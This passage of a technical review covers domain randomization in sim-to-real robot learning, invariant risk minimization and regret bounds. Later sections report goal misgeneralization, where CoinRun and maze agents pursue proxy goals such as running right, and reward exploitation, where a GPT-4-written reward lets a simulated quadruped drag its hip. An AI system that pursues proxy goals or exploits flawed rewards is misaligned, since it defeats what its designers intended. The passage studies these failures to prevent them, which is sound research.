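Baik and Lee did not test the six categories separately, which they list as a limitation. They did remove other ingredients, and without about 22,000 recordings of the policy's own attempts in other simulated homes, success in the mock kitchen fell from 38 to 14 of 100. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports a system that succeeded in 14 of 40 real trials, and it also leaves the contribution of randomization to future work. Neither study therefore provides an independent check of Jin's ranking.

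### What the instruction adds

A network that takes an instruction as input can pursue a different goal in each episode, but only if training makes it depend on the words. In Jin's study, every task has its own objects, so a network could imitate the demonstrations perfectly from the images alone. For example, a bell on the table means that the task is to press the bell. Randomizing textures, lights and table heights would not change this, because the bell would still be in every image of the bell task. The network could then learn to do the usual task for the scene as a proxy for doing what the instruction names.

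SimVLA's training data are better in this respect because they include putting an apple in a bowl and putting it beside the bowl, which require different actions with the same objects. Its real-robot tests scored only progress on the instructed task, so a robot that skilfully did a different task would count as an ordinary failure.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models in scenes that suggested one task while the instruction named another, which neither Jin and colleagues nor Baik and Lee did. The models included OpenVLA-OFT, the design that Jin used. They first deleted the instructions from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 83 to 98% of trials in three of the four groups of tasks. In the fourth group, where all tasks share one scene and mainly the words distinguish them, success fell from 98% to 10%. The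 network had learned to use the instruction only where the image left the task open.

Fang and colleagues then kept the familiar scenes and gave instructions for different but feasible tasks.

| Model | Touched the instructed object | Completed the instructed task | Completed the trained task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π<sub>0</sub> | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
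| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Lack of skill can explain some of the failures to complete a new task, but not why the models so often carried out the old one. When the team removed the old task's object from one group of scenes, average success at the instructed tasks rose from 20% to 40%. These models had not trained with Jin's randomizations, so the test doesn't directly show what those would have changed.

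One remedy leaves the trained model as it is and amplifies the effect of the words. The team computes the action with the instruction and the action from the picture alone, and then moves further in the direction of the difference:

action = a<sub>picture</sub> + ω ( a<sub>picture and words</sub> − a<sub>picture</sub> )

With ω = 1.5 and a separately trained picture-only network, π<sub>0.5</sub> completed 21.7% of the instructed tasks instead of 13.2%. Setting ω too high made its movements less accurate.

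The other remedy is to change the training data so that the same scene appears with different instructions. *CAST* (2025) added alternative instructions with matching actions to existing recordings, which doubled success at manipulation when distractors made several tasks plausible. Benchmarks have also begun to include such cases. For example, one of the 19 kinds of disturbance in *Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al., 2026) replaces the instruction with one from another task.

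Fang and colleagues found that even one or two demonstrations of an alternative task can help. They trained π<sub>0.5</sub> on 20 real demonstrations of one task in each scene, plus none, one or two of each alternative task. Across four alternative tasks, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of them, 8 with one of each and 22 with two of each.

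## What training across many environments can identify

The extra demonstrations in Fang's last experiment probably helped so much because they were the only training examples in which following the instruction differed from doing the usual task for the scene. Likewise, randomized simulations can distinguish two rules that a policy might learn only if they include a case where the rules lead to different actions. A model with two inputs is enough to work through the mathematics.

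### Two features and one label

Suppose a detector has to label objects by shape. Write s for the shape, with s = 1 for a cube and s = −1 for a ball, so the correct label is y = s. Write c for the colour, with c = 1 for red and c = −1 for blue. In the plain simulator every cube is red and every ball is blue, so c always equals s. The detector multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

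prediction = a·s + b·c

Training looks for the weights with the smallest average squared error. Since c equals s in every picture, that error is

loss in the plain simulator = (1 − a − b)²

This is zero whenever a + b = 1, so a detector can fit perfectly using shape alone, colour alone or a mix of the two. More pictures from the same simulator would not change this. If training starts with both weights at zero and adjusts them step by step, they receive identical updates and both end at 0.5.

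Now suppose the program picks the colour at random in a share p of the pictures. In those pictures colour carries no information about shape, and the loss becomes

loss with random colours = (1 − p)(1 − a − b)² + p[(1 − a)² + b²]

The part in square brackets is zero only if a = 1 and b = 0. So for any p above zero, however small, only the detector that uses shape and ignores colour now fits perfectly.

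| Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Loss, plain simulator | Loss, random colours | Output for a blue cube (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5p | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2p | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 2p | 3 |

If 1% of the pictures have random colours, the colour-only detector mislabels 0.5% of all the pictures, so its loss is only 0.02. In theory, training rules out this detector, but a real training run may not remove so small an error. The next section discusses this problem.

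An arbitrarily small share of pictures with random colours is enough only because the detector receives the shape without error. If the picture is blurred, so that the detector receives s plus random noise with a variance of 0.25, colour helps whenever it is still linked to shape. If half the pictures have random colours, the best weights are 0.75 on the blurred shape and 0.125 on colour. If all of them have random colours, the best weights are 0.8 and 0. This is a good reason to randomize colour in every picture, as Tobin and colleagues did.

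### Randomization as intervention

In statistics, an intervention means setting a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. Picking an object's colour at random is an intervention on colour. It breaks the link between colour and shape but leaves the rule connecting shape to the label unchanged.

Rabinovitz, Grupen and Tamar (2021), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization*, put this in general terms. They write a picture as o(x, e), where x stands for the relevant properties, such as an object's position, and e for the irrelevant ones, such as its texture. The program draws x and e independently, and training minimizes

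L = E<sub>e</sub> E<sub>x</sub> E<sub>y|x,e</sub> [ l( o(x, e), y ) ]

where l measures the error on one picture. If the label y does not depend on e, some network that ignores e is among the best possible. The proof is short. Take any network and find the texture e* on which its average error is lowest. A network that treated every picture as if it had texture e* would have that same low error on all textures, so its overall average would be at least as good.

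The proof assumes that the network can separate x from e in one of its layers, which Rabinovitz and colleagues admit is idealistic. It also shows only that ignoring the texture is one of the best solutions, and training may still produce a worse one.

The condition that the label must not depend on e is easy to violate by accident. Rabinovitz and colleagues studied networks that learn without human labels, by picking out the true next frame of a video from a set of frames. If each simulated video has its own random texture, the texture alone is a good way to recognize the right frame. That frame serves as the label and contains the texture, so the label depends on e, and adding more random textures makes the shortcut more useful. They found that networks trained this way stored the random textures. They fixed this by rendering the earlier and later frames with different random textures, so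 that matching textures no longer helped.

Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, asked which randomizations are safe for a robot that learns from rewards. They used bisimulation, which treats two states as equivalent for a task if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads to equivalent states. An intervention is safe if the task after it is bisimilar to the task before. Changing the tablecloth is safe, but recolouring the target in a task about reaching a red goal is not, because colour identifies the target. Random colours made the detector fail to find the red block for the same reason.

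Mozifian and colleagues argue that the variation does not have to be realistic, only that whatever differs in reality must also vary in training. Tobin's success with flat colours is consistent with this. They also suggest that an extreme friction value would be enough, but their theorem on safe interventions does not support that, because friction changes what happens when the robot acts. The theorem is also slightly overstated. It calls an intervention valid if it improves generalization, but the proof shows only that the intervention leaves the reward and the dynamics unchanged. In their introduction, they warn that varying irrelevant factors can make transfer worse.

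They also prove that training data can be used to identify which state variables directly cause the reward if the reward depends linearly on those variables, the noise is Gaussian, and the data include an intervention on every variable. Randomizing fifty variables and leaving one fixed does not meet the last condition.

### Learning from environments nobody designed

That theorem rests on earlier work for scientists who cannot randomize every variable they want to. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from data collected under several conditions, such as gene measurements before and after unknown disturbances. It assumes that nothing interfered directly with the target variable, so the target's relation to its direct causes is the same in every environment, while its relation to other variables usually shifts.

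Their method tests every subset of the variables and keeps a subset if the same prediction formula, with the same spread of errors, works in all environments. It then reports only the variables that appear in every subset it kept. With data from a single environment, it never reports any variables. Adding environments can lengthen the list of causes that could in principle be identified, but never shorten it.

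To identify shape as a cause in the detector example, the method needs environments with different proportions of cubes and balls, as well as random colours. Suppose one environment is the plain simulator and the other has random colours, with cubes and balls equally common in both. The method rejects colour alone, because colour predicts the label in one environment but not in the other. It accepts shape alone, but it also accepts the empty subset, because the labels are half 1 and half −1 in both environments. No variable therefore appears in every accepted subset, so the method can't identify shape as a cause. Finding a good predictor is easier, and ordinary training on random colours can do it without establishing a cause.

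Testing every subset quickly becomes impractical, and it makes no sense for individual pixels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) therefore turned the idea into a training objective for neural networks. Its motivating example is a network that labels green landscapes as cows because most photographs of cows show pastures. If 80% of the cows in one collection and 90% in another stand on grass, the difference suggests that grass is an unreliable cue. Engineers normally mix the collections, which discards this information.

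They illustrate the problem with a variable Y that has a cause X₁ and an effect X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance v, Y = X₁ + noise with variance v, X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

A formula that predicts Y from X₁ alone always gives X₁ a weight of 1. A formula that uses both variables puts weight v/(v + 1) on the effect, X₂, which is 0.91 when v is 10 and 0.95 when v is 20. Pooling the two environments gives a weight of about 0.94. The pooled formula is the most accurate on the training data, but if someone sets X₂ to a million, its prediction is wrong by about 940,000.

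Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation Φ of the input, meaning a set of features computed from it, such that one classifier w on top of Φ is the best possible in every environment at once:

minimize Σ<sub>e</sub> R<sup>e</sup>(w∘Φ), subject to: w minimizes R<sup>e</sup>(w∘Φ) in each environment e

R<sup>e</sup> is the average error in environment e. Here Φ has to drop X₂, because the best weight on X₂ differs between environments. In practice the method adds a penalty that grows as w moves away from the optimum in any environment.

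Arjovsky and colleagues also built a test from handwritten digits. The label agrees with the digit 75% of the time in every set, and with the colour 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another and 10% in the test set. A classifier that uses colour is therefore right 85% of the time in training but 10% in the test, while one that uses the digit is right 75% of the time in both.

*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes a similar coloured-digit task on which IRM never beat ordinary training, even with the original code and two ways of dividing the data into environments. Converting the pictures to grey worked perfectly. On this task, removing colour because it was already known to be irrelevant was far more effective than relying on IRM to discover that.

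### How many environments it takes

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when IRM succeeds. They divide the features into invariant ones, whose link with the label is the same in every environment, and environmental ones, whose link varies. If the image is a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more environments than environmental features. With fewer environments, the best solution to the IRM problem uses environmental features and has a lower training error than the right predictor.

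An invented example shows how training across many environments can fail to rule out a bad feature. In this example, a feature's strength is the distance between its averages for the two labels, and the amount of noise is the same everywhere.

| Environment | Strength of colour | Strength of background | Strength of colour + background |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

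With only environments A and B, colour and background each look unreliable, but their sum is equally informative in both, so IRM treats the sum as invariant. Adding environment C, where neither feature is linked to the label, shows that it is not. Each new environment rules out one such combination, so photographs, which may contain thousands of environmental features, could require thousands of environments.

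The result is worse for non-linear mixtures, which are closer to real pictures. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that ignores environmental features on inputs close to the training environments and uses them on all other inputs. It scores almost perfectly on IRM's training objective. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like a network trained in the ordinary way, and if the link between the environmental features and the label is reversed there, it is wrong nearly every time. A guarantee requires training environments that roughly cover the space of possible environments, and they point out that ordinary training on the pooled data could then be expected to do just as well.

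Their results don't mean that IRM always fails. Arjovsky and colleagues found that two environments were often enough in their experiments, and they regard the large number of environments required by the theory as pessimistic. But none of these papers proves when two are enough for data such as photographs.

### What the designer of a simulator can choose

Domain randomization is ordinary training on pooled data, combined with an attempt to cover the space. One advantage over methods for found data is that engineers can give every picture an independent random colour instead of waiting for environments in which colour happens to vary. This puts all the training data in environment C. In Arjovsky's example, replacing X₂ with random numbers in every sample would bring its weight to zero with a single environment. Rosenfeld's requirement on the number of environments does not apply here because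 the theorem excludes features with zero strength.

The designer can also render one scene twice with different textures, as Rabinovitz and colleagues did, and knows the correct label exactly. But someone has to decide which factors are irrelevant.

A simulator can vary only the factors that someone built into it. Add a third input g to the detector, for glare, and suppose that the renderer never produces glare:

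prediction = a·s + b·c + k·g

Since g is 0 in every training picture, the weight k never affects the loss, and training leaves it at its initial value. On a real picture with g = 1, the output shifts by k, and training with more random colours would not prevent this. In a deep network the same weights process every part of the picture, so training does change the response to glare, but it does not push it towards the correct one. Sadeghi and Levine's drone had this problem with the glass door, and OpenAI's hand had it with the screw holes.

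A factor can also be present in the simulator but tied to another, as size was tied to shape in Tobin's training images. Randomizing textures did not separate them.

### When the best action depends on hidden physics

Randomized friction, unlike randomized colour, can call for adaptation, and this is the case that Chen and colleagues analysed. Write M for the number of environments in the set that they use as a model of the simulator, one of which is the real world. They assume that training finds the policy with the highest average reward over the whole set. The sim-to-real gap is then

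gap = reward of the best policy for the real world − reward of the trained policy in the real world

where the best policy knows the real dynamics from the start. Since a robot can lose at most one point per step in their set-up, the worst possible gap over an episode of H steps is H.

The proof compares the trained policy with a simple one that first tries actions whose outcomes differ between the environments, rules out the environments that don't match, and then does whatever is best in the one that remains. Suppose this simple policy never loses more than C points in any environment. Its total loss over all M environments is then at most M × C. The trained policy has the highest average reward, so its total loss can't be larger. Even if all of that loss fell on the real environment, it would be at most M × C.

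The size of C depends on how easily the policy can tell the environments apart. If every pair differs clearly in the outcome of at least one action, the gap grows like log³H, which is very slow for long episodes. If some environments are nearly identical, the gap grows like √H, ignoring a logarithmic factor. For a robot that acts for 10,000 steps, √H is 100, which averages to a loss of about 0.01 points per step.

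The square root comes from a trade-off between the size of a mistake and the time it takes to notice it. If choosing the wrong environment loses Δ points per step, it takes roughly 1/Δ² steps to notice the mistake.

| Cost of the mistake per step | Steps needed to notice it | Total loss over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 (longer than the episode) | 10 |

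A policy soon detects large differences between environments, and small differences cause little loss, so intermediate differences cause the most. Chen and colleagues prove that every policy has a loss of this order in at least one set of environments.

Memory is essential to these results. A policy that acts only on the present state can't rule out any of the possible environments, so it keeps making the same compromise. In the earlier example of the two grips, that compromise lost 10 points per episode. If points build up steadily, doubling the length of the episode doubles the loss. With memory, most of the loss comes from the first few tries. Chen and colleagues conclude that without memory the loss can grow in proportion to the episode length H. That is the worst case, and the Laikago, which walked well without memory, was far from it.

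The analysis makes the demanding assumption that the robot can get from any state to any other within a limited expected number of steps. Chen and colleagues consider this natural for a robot arm, which can always move back. Without this assumption, the gap can be proportional to H. OpenAI's block task violates it because a dropped block ends the trial, and a policy might drop the block while still identifying how slippery it is.

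Real simulators also draw friction and mass from continuous ranges, so the chance of drawing exactly the real environment is zero. The proof then assumes that the policy's reward changes gradually between similar environments. The bound on the gap, again of order √H, is divided by the probability of drawing an environment close to the real one. If "close" means landing in the correct half of all twenty ranges in the first section's example, the bound becomes about a million times larger and exceeds H for any realistic episode length. The policy may still do well, but this theorem can't be used to explain why.

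Even with few environments, the formulas describe how the loss grows with episode length H, not how large it is. Ignoring constants, log³H is larger than √H until H reaches about 20 million steps, which is almost three weeks for a robot hand that acts twelve times a second.

### What a successful policy must have learned

Chen and colleagues start from the training and derive how well the policy does. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, instead assume that an agent already does well under a very large set of changes to its environment. They conclude that it must have learned a causal model, meaning a description of which variables influence which others and how strongly.

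The changes are local interventions, each of which alters a variable regardless of the values of the others, for example by fixing it, shifting it by a constant or flipping it. They also include mixtures, which apply one intervention with some probability and another otherwise. The agent knows which change has occurred. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. If the agent has zero regret under all of these mixtures, then in almost all environments an outside observer can reconstruct the full causal model of everything that influences the reward, using only the agent's choices. If the regret is small, the observer gets an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to the regret.

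The reconstruction works by finding where the agent changes its decision. In an invented example, a sorting machine labels each arriving block as wet or dry and earns a point for each correct label. Normally 80% of the blocks are wet, so the best label is "wet". If someone dries each block beforehand with probability m, and the machine knows m, the share of wet blocks is 0.8 × (1 − m). This share falls below one half when m exceeds 0.375, and the best label becomes "dry". An observer who sees the machine switch at 0.375 can calculate that 80% of blocks are normally wet, although the machine never outputs that number. By intervening on other variables, such as the rain outside the warehouse, the observer can work out in a similar way how each one affects the blocks.

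The theorem shows that the agent has learned the causal model only in the sense that its choices across all the interventions contain the same information as the model. It does not show that a network stores anything like a diagram. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after such interventions, whatever the reward.

Policies trained by domain randomization fall well short of the theorem's condition, for several reasons:

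- The theorem requires good performance under interventions on every variable that influences the reward, with mixtures of any proportions. OpenAI's block-turning hand trained on one fixed distribution with limited ranges, and with no variation at all in anything the simulator left out.
- Regret has to be low under each change separately, while domain randomization maximizes only the average reward.
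- The agent's decision must not affect the environment that determines the reward. This is true of a detector that labels pictures but not of a hand that turns a block. Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to such tasks, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with an extension to sequential decisions in 2025.
- The best decision has to depend on the environment. If one gait is close to ideal on every floor in the training range, a policy can do well without any information about floors.

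The theorem covers only variables that influence the reward, so it doesn't suggest that a network has to model a tablecloth's colour to ignore it. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with a smaller set of changes to have learned part of the causal model. OpenAI's Rubik's Cube policy is consistent with this, since the policy's memory held much more information about the cube's size than about its mass, which probably mattered less.

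That policy also had to work out the physics, while Richens and Everitt's agent knows which change has occurred. Knowing makes the task easier, so an uninformed agent that does equally well must have learned everything an informed one must learn. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* concerns agents that observe only their own history, and notes that any information they have about the particular environment must then be in their memory.

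Finally, Richens and Everitt assume that the reward rule is fixed and that the observer knows it. In the sorting example, a switch at m = 0.375 would also fit a machine that earns four points for correctly labelling a wet block and one for a dry block, in a warehouse where 32% of the blocks are wet. An observer who did not know the scoring could not distinguish the two cases from that switch alone. They could distinguish them if someone wetted or dried every block at random in known proportions, because the first machine would switch labels when half the blocks were wet and the second when a fifth were.

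## Does randomization settle the goal? Coin games, mazes and robot rewards

Two faults in training can make a skilful policy do the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralization, the reward function is right, but the policy learns a proxy goal that scores just as well in the training environments. In reward misspecification, the reward function gives high scores to behaviour that the engineers did not want. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple way to tell them apart, which is to use the training reward to score the policy when it misbehaves in a new environment. A misgeneralizing policy scores poorly, while a policy that learned from a misspecified reward scores well.

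Randomization can rule out a proxy if it varies something that separates the proxy from the intended goal, but it doesn't fix a misspecified reward, which is the same in every randomized copy of the simulator.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues studied goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Collecting the coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any, so the reward matches the intended goal. The team trained a neural network to play from the screen image on about 100,000 program-generated levels. The levels differed in layout and appearance, which is domain randomization applied to a game. But in every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

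For the test, the team moved the coin to a random reachable place. The trained player still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Running to the right had earned full reward in all training levels.

A player that only runs to the right will still collect some coins by accident, so its success rate can be misleadingly high. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, repeated the training and found that the player got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels. A baseline player, used to measure how often the coin is collected by accident, got it in 55.5%. The trained player did not seek out the coin, and the paper suggests that it did slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

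Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of players with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels made the players go for a moved coin much more often, and larger shares helped further. All the players had trained on varied layouts, but varying the layout alone could not separate "get the coin" from "run to the right", because both goals called for the same behaviour in every layout with the coin in its usual place.

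How much the target's position must vary in training depends on the task. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues placed the training coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and the player then went for coins anywhere in the level. But Langosco's team found that limited variation was not enough in a maze game where a mouse had to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner in training, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the team placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

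Varied layouts may even be necessary for this kind of failure. Langosco and colleagues argue that a player trained on too few levels memorizes sequences of button presses, which stop working as soon as anything changes. Randomization gives a policy the general skills it needs to pursue a wrong goal competently in a new place.

### What the player had learned instead

The player might have learned to run to the right, or to run to the wall beside the coin. To find out, the team let the player pass through the wall at the end of the level. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and continued to the right.

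The critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. So the policy and the critic learned different proxies from one training run with a correct reward, and behaviour in the training levels could not have revealed either.

Training levels sometimes leave open what the designers want. In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the team then offered the mouse a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and no training level distinguished the two. The red-block example has the same ambiguity, but this maze involved no randomized colours.

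A proxy can also be a useful step towards the goal. In a third game, the player earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the player went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

A policy that fails might be pursuing another goal or might just be incompetent. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two cases by comparing two explanations of the path τ that a player takes:

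p<sub>agent</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>R</sub> p(τ | R) η(R)

p<sub>device</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>d</sub> p(τ | d) η(d)

Here R is a possible goal and d is a fixed rule that links what is in front of the player to a movement. The weight η measures how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. The policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average, p<sub>agent</sub> is larger than p<sub>device</sub>.

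The team tested the method on paths in a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that goal pursuit had produced a path leading efficiently to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. However, the team had generated these paths with simple rules, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger problems. The evidence about the CoinRun player comes from its behavior when the team moved the coin or opened the wall.

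### Why a few revealing levels may not be enough

In theory, any share above zero of randomly coloured pictures ruled out the colour detector in the last section. But real training stops when the policy is close to the best possible score, and a very rare failure hardly changes the average.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They write V<sup>R</sup>(π; θ) for the average total reward that policy π earns in level θ under goal R. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy scores more than C below the best possible score on the true goal. Training on a non-distinguishing level therefore provides no reason to reject the policies that are best for the proxy.

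Regret is again the reward that a policy loses compared with the best possible one, here in a single level:

regret(π; θ) = max<sub>π′</sub> V<sup>R</sup>(π′; θ) − V<sup>R</sup>(π; θ)

Ordinary training with domain randomization maximizes average reward. The alternative, minimax regret, minimizes the policy's largest regret over all levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.1% of the training levels are distinguishing, and that training accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best.

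| Policy | Loss in ordinary levels | Loss in distinguishing levels | Average loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the coin perfectly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to the coin a little clumsily | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Runs right and ignores the coin | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |

The policy that ignores the coin has an average loss of 0.001, which is well within the tolerance and lower than that of the policy that goes to the coin a little clumsily. But its largest regret is 1, a hundred times the tolerance, so it fails under minimax regret, while the other two policies pass.

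Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version for rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, β their share after deployment and ε the tolerance. If α is no larger than ε, then some policy that is acceptable in training is ideal for the proxy after deployment but falls more than β × C short on the true goal. The policy in the proof follows the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, and so within the tolerance. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy. That depends on what the network learns most easily, and Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal.

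Their second theorem states that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also scores within ε of the best possible on the true goal, whatever mixture of levels it meets after deployment. The proof assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy is ideal in every level and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore also on average over any mixture.

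This assumption suits a maze that the player sees from above, but not a robot that has to discover how slippery a block is. The robot can't avoid some regret, and the guarantee is weaker by that amount. The theorem also covers only levels the simulator can produce, and it requires the reward to be correct even in rare levels.

Regret works better here than training on the levels where the policy scores worst. Some mazes have walls all around the cheese, so every policy scores zero in them. A program that chose levels by lowest score would keep choosing these mazes, even though the policy learns nothing from them. Their regret is zero because no policy could have done better, so a program that chose levels by highest regret would avoid them.

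### Choosing training levels by regret

To test the theory, the team built three games on a 13 × 13 grid, modelled on those of Langosco's team. They trained policies with shares of distinguishing levels ranging from 0.001% to 10%, then tested each policy mostly on distinguishing levels. The last column of the table shows roughly how large the share had to be before domain randomization produced a policy that pursued the true goal.

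| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | cheese away from the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 and 10 | 10% |

Below these shares, the policies still did well in ordinary levels but competently pursued the proxy in the distinguishing ones. In two of the three games, even a share of 1% was not enough. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the dish game.

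The regret methods estimate the policy's regret in each new level, store the levels with the highest regret, and train the policy on stored levels. If the policy ignores the cheese, levels where the cheese is away from the corner have high regret, so the methods train on them repeatedly. One method, prioritized level replay, can store only levels that the ordinary generator has produced. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels. In the main experiments, these changes moved walls and starting positions but never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

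In the corner game, all the regret methods produced cheese-seeking policies even when only 1% of levels were distinguishing levels. Domain randomization failed at that share. The strongest regret method, ACCEL with exact regret, worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

Computing exact regret requires knowing the best possible score for every level. The team could calculate these scores because the games are small. For the keys and chests, their program compared 21,600 orders of collection. This kind of calculation is not practical for a robot hand turning a block. The other versions therefore estimated the best possible score as the highest score any policy reached in that level during training.

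This estimate failed badly in the game with keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than plain domain randomization. Suppose the best route through a level earns 0.9, but the policy always collects the spare keys first and earns 0.5. The highest recorded score is 0.5, so the estimated regret is zero and the program discards a level that could have corrected the policy. Chests are rare in the distinguishing levels, so the policy is unlikely to find the better route by chance.

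The other regret methods also failed below a threshold, and no method can repeat a kind of level that never appears. In a further experiment, ACCEL succeeded with no distinguishing levels in the original set, but only when its random changes could create them, for example by moving the cheese.

These results also bear on automatic domain randomization, which, according to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, nobody had tested for goal misgeneralization. If the algorithm randomized the coin's position, a player that ignored the coin would do badly once the coin had moved far enough, and the algorithm would stop widening the range of positions. A regret method would instead train more on the levels where the player did badly. Automatic domain randomization might still succeed if small changes in position were enough to teach the player to go for the coin, as Shah and colleagues found.

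OpenAI's robot hands avoided the problem by a simpler route, since the network received each random target as an input.

### A reward that worked only in simulation

All of this assumes that the reward is right. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) had to change the reward before a policy would run on their robot at all. They used GPT-4, a language model, to write both the reward function and the randomization ranges for the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot that had to run forward at 2 m/s. GPT-4 wrote several rewards as code, a program trained a policy on each, and GPT-4 then used the simulated results to revise the best reward.

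In one version, GPT-4 received only the task. In another, the instructions added that the policy would run on a real robot, that its body should stay level at a height of 0.34 m, and that its legs should move smoothly and stay within their joint limits. Neither version randomized the physics.

| Instructions to GPT-4 | Speed in simulation | Speed on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1.83 m/s | 0 m/s |
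| Task and safety | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |

The policy from the first version dragged three feet and its hip along the simulated ground. On the real floor, it fell on its face at the starting line. Its reward was

exp( −(v − 2)² / 2 ) − 0.25 × (change in action) − 0.25 × (rotation speed of the body)

where v is the forward speed. Nothing in it depends on the height of the body or on which parts touch the ground. The reward from the second version multiplied five factors, for speed, height, level posture, joint limits and smoothness. A robot that ran at exactly 2 m/s with its body 20 cm too low would keep at most 37% of the full score, because the height factor would be e<sup>−5 × 0.2</sup>.

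The robot trained with the worse reward moved faster in simulation. Ma and colleagues explain that choosing rewards by how well they do in simulation favours those without safety terms, because a policy can often score higher by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally.

### Which exploits randomization can remove

The dragging gait scored well because the reward did not penalize it and because dragging a hip was a fast way to travel in the simulator. Randomization can change only the simulator. The invented scores below are for a robot that earns points for reaching a destination quickly, sometimes with a parcel on its back.

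| Behaviour | Slippery floor | Rough floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drags its hip | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Walks | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Drops the parcel at the start | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Carries the parcel | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |

If the simulator contains only the slippery floor, dragging beats walking by 10 points to 8. Adding rough floors reverses the order, because dragging depends on one property of the simulated floor. Dropping the parcel, on the other hand, scores higher on both floors. The reward counts only the robot's arrival, and the robot is faster without the load. An average of positive differences is always positive, so for any distribution P of floors,

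E<sub>λ∼P</sub> [ score of dropping in λ − score of carrying in λ ] > 0

Randomizing more widely can't change this. Minimax regret doesn't help either, because it uses the same reward, and under that reward carrying the parcel has a regret of 2 on each floor. The engineers have to change the reward, for example by giving points only when the parcel arrives.

Ma and colleagues did not train a policy on the faulty reward with randomized physics, so it is unknown whether varying the friction would have removed the dragging gait. It might have, since the gait failed on a real floor. Or it might have produced another awkward gait that worked on every simulated floor.

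Some simulator errors affect the reward directly. The same project trained a LEAP Hand to rotate a cube, and the simulator sometimes falsely reported extreme rotation speeds, so the team told GPT-4 to aim for a modest speed of 0.25 radians per second. The rotation reward GPT-4 wrote is capped at 1.25 points per step, so a false reading of 50 radians per second could not earn 50 points.

### Choosing the ranges to suit the reward

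The randomization ranges made a difference even with an acceptable reward. Ma and colleagues trained a policy without randomization, then changed one physical quantity at a time in the simulator and recorded the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeded. These limits depend on the reward, because a different reward would have produced a policy with different weaknesses. GPT-4 received the limits and proposed 16 sets of narrower ranges. The team trained policies on each set and tested them on a 5-metre track. All the policies in the table used the reward with safety terms.

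| Randomization ranges | Average speed on the robot |
|---|---|
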